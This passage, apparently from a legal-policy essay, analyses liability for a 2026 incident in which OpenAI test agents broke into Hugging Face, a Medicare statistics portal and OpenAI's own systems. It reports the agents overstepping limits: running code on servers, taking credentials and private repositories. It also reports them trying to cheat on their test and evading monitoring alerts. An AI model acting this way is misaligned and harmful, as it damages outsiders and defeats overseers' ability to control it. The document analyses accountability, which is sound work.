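In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at a service OpenAI didn't name. The agents breached OpenAI's own internal systems too, and could read 956 stored secrets.

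Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that the agents were its own and announced this the next day. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had "immediately started working with Hugging Face".

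That was quick if the count starts on July 20. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, start eight weeks earlier. They assembled this sequence largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission, and nobody shut them down |
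| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided the test could continue |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed a serious breach inside OpenAI's research environment |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after partial fixes |
| July 10–13 | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training and inference, and finally found one last version still running |

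OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for complete records of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers working on defenses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time.

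### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent doing internal research on medicine spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

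OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from the breach itself, but the 29 days after August 12 are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the incident.

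The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. Until then, somebody else could presumably have used the same weakness. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have found the breach without the email.

Kwon apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, but should have told those affected much sooner. He accepted that the response was "not good enough" but described the breach as accidental. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately. By the time of the hearing,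 it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. An Australian taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime.

### Whether OpenAI was an innocent owner

The three conditions for an innocent owner (no intent, no profit, and not letting known harm continue) do not fit OpenAI easily, because it built the agents, ran them and held nearly all the evidence. In Ana's case, by contrast, the bank, the supplier and the owner can each check part of what the others say.

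OpenAI probably meets the first condition. It meant to run risky tests with weakened safeguards, but no public evidence shows that it meant to attack Hugging Face or Medicare. A lawsuit discussed below alleges that staff or officers acted with knowledge or "willful blindness". OpenAI would fail this condition if a court agreed, but choosing to run a dangerous test is closer to carelessness, which the definition leaves out.

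The second condition is less clear than it looks. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get answers to the test they were taking, and a score obtained by cheating is useless to a company that wants to know what its model can do. But OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using methods OpenAI didn't intend. A developer could be said to profit if it kept and sold a model improved in this way, or if it kept the data its agents had taken.

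OpenAI has the most trouble with the third condition. It already knew in early July that the same group of tests had caused a serious breach of its own systems, and it resumed them anyway. It can say that it could not have let the harm to Hugging Face continue, because it learned of that harm only after the intrusion was over. But suppose Ana saw her assistant try and fail to pay a stranger on Monday, changed one setting and left it running. If it succeeded on Thursday, few people would call her innocent of Thursday's loss. It is more sensible to read the condition as covering earlier warnings like these, and on that reading OpenAI was not an innocent owner in the Hugging Face case.

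In the Medicare case, OpenAI apparently learned of the breach after it was over, so it may well meet all three conditions, but it didn't tell the agency for another 29 days. The conditions don't cover this delay because an owner who has lost her own money is herself the victim and doesn't need to be warned. An owner whose agent harms someone else should have to meet a fourth condition, that she told the victim promptly.

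A developer can still be an innocent owner under this test, but it would have to stop testing the agents at the first sign that they were leaving their permitted environment. It would also have to warn anyone the agents might have reached, without waiting until it had worked out every detail.

### What an owner owes to outsiders

Agency law starts with what the owner allowed. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain that a human agent's authority includes whatever he reasonably understands the task to require, even if unstated. An agent who exceeds that authority can be personally liable. In their example, an agent with a $100 limit spends $150 on a delivery and may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software has no money and can't be deterred by penalties, so the owner, the supplier or the outsider has to pay the $50.

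They also point out that disclosure matters in agency law because an outsider needs to know whom an agent works for. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it, so it couldn't ask their owner to stop them or claim compensation.

Agency law is most useful for contracts and payments, but a US court would turn to tort law for injuries and break-ins. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, argues that this rule doesn't apply to AI agents, because they are neither employees nor legal persons who can commit a tort. If it did apply, he thinks OpenAI would probably be liable, because the agents were pursuing the goal it had set. Similarly, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who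 does his job too violently, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival, because he is acting for himself.

Without that rule, the outsider usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so an outsider whose only loss is a week of staff time may recover nothing.

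An ordinary owner could face the same kind of claim. Suppose the outsider who hijacked Ana's assistant also used her email account to send her friend Ben a false invoice, and Ben paid $900. If anyone finds the outsider, Ben can sue him. To recover the money from Ana, Ben would probably have to show that she was careless, for example that she had seen odd messages in her sent folder the day before and left the assistant running.

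Weil wants strict liability for companies that develop the most advanced AI, which would make them pay for harm however careful they were. The law already applies this rule to blasting and keeping wild animals, because some danger remains even when people take every reasonable precaution. He argues that a victim of an AI agent can hardly prove what reasonable care would have been when even developers can't verify that a model will behave safely. The developer also holds the evidence. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk in any part of its work.

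There are good arguments for keeping a fault requirement. Strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally covered physical harm from uncommon activities, while most agent incidents involve data or money, and agents are becoming common. A company that has to pay for harm even when its test was careful may also run fewer tests, and so fail to find some dangers before they reach the public. Weil acknowledges that OpenAI's decision to weaken the safeguards may have been reasonable given what it knew and the benefits of the test.

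He was writing soon after OpenAI's admission in July, before its August report revealed the missed warnings. Proving fault looks easier now. Nguyen and colleagues treat the incident as a series of ordinary operational failures, and a court can decide whether staff should have stopped a test after an alarm without understanding how a language model works. That weakens the argument for strict liability in this case. It weakens the general argument less, since outsiders know about the alarms mainly because OpenAI chose to publish a report, and the next developer might not.

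It may be best to hold developers strictly liable when they test powerful agents with weakened safeguards, and to hold owners like Ana liable only if they were at fault. The developer chooses the test and can stop it, while Ana can't inspect the model she uses. According to Weil, similar bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer pay for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, starting before a model's release, because strict liability can't help a victim if the developer has no money.

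Lotz (2026) explains in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's unfair competition law. The group says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. It wants an order against further unauthorized access, so even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

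### Which bank steps still work

| Bank step | Computing bill | Deleted or disclosed data | Harm to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick hold | Works if the provider can block new servers | Protects only what the agent hasn't yet reached | Works if the deployer acts on its own alarms |
| Prompt notice | Limits the bill | Lets people change passwords and save backups | Lets the victim close the weakness |
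| Restored access | Works once the owner has removed unwanted users and servers | Works for the account, but not always for the data | The outsider has to secure its own systems too |
| Fixed loss cap | None at AWS | None | None |
| Deadline for deciding a claim | None at AWS | None, though some laws set one for notice | None outside court |
| Someone who must pay first | No; the provider may reduce the bill | No | No |

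As in Ana's case, no one needs to know the cause before placing a quick hold. Deciding who should place it is harder, because Ana's bank has its own reason to block a suspicious payment, but a developer that halts a test delays its own research. Someone with no stake in finishing the test should have the power to stop it.

Ana reports the problem to her bank, but here the deployer has to warn whoever was harmed, a stranger who may mistake the warning for a hoax. If a government agency was harmed, an email to a public mailbox isn't enough. The deployer should phone the agency's security staff and the national cybersecurity authority, and keep trying until someone replies.

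Companies have begun to write their own notice rules. On September 16, OpenAI released a framework for reporting its models' misbehavior, along with six reports, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The framework puts cases that affect another organization on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. Security can be a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim privately. Australia is considering whether to make reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents compulsory, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome.

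The $50 cap protects Ana because her bank absorbs the rest of the loss. If the law capped what OpenAI owed Hugging Face at $50, Hugging Face would bear the rest, even though it never chose to deal with OpenAI's agents. A cap makes sense here only if an insurer or a common fund pays for the loss above it.

Small victims suffer most when there is no first payer. Hugging Face could afford to investigate the intrusion and then ask for computing power instead of damages. Ben can't hire a lawyer over $900, and neither Ana's email provider nor the assistant's supplier has to refund him while they argue about who is at fault.
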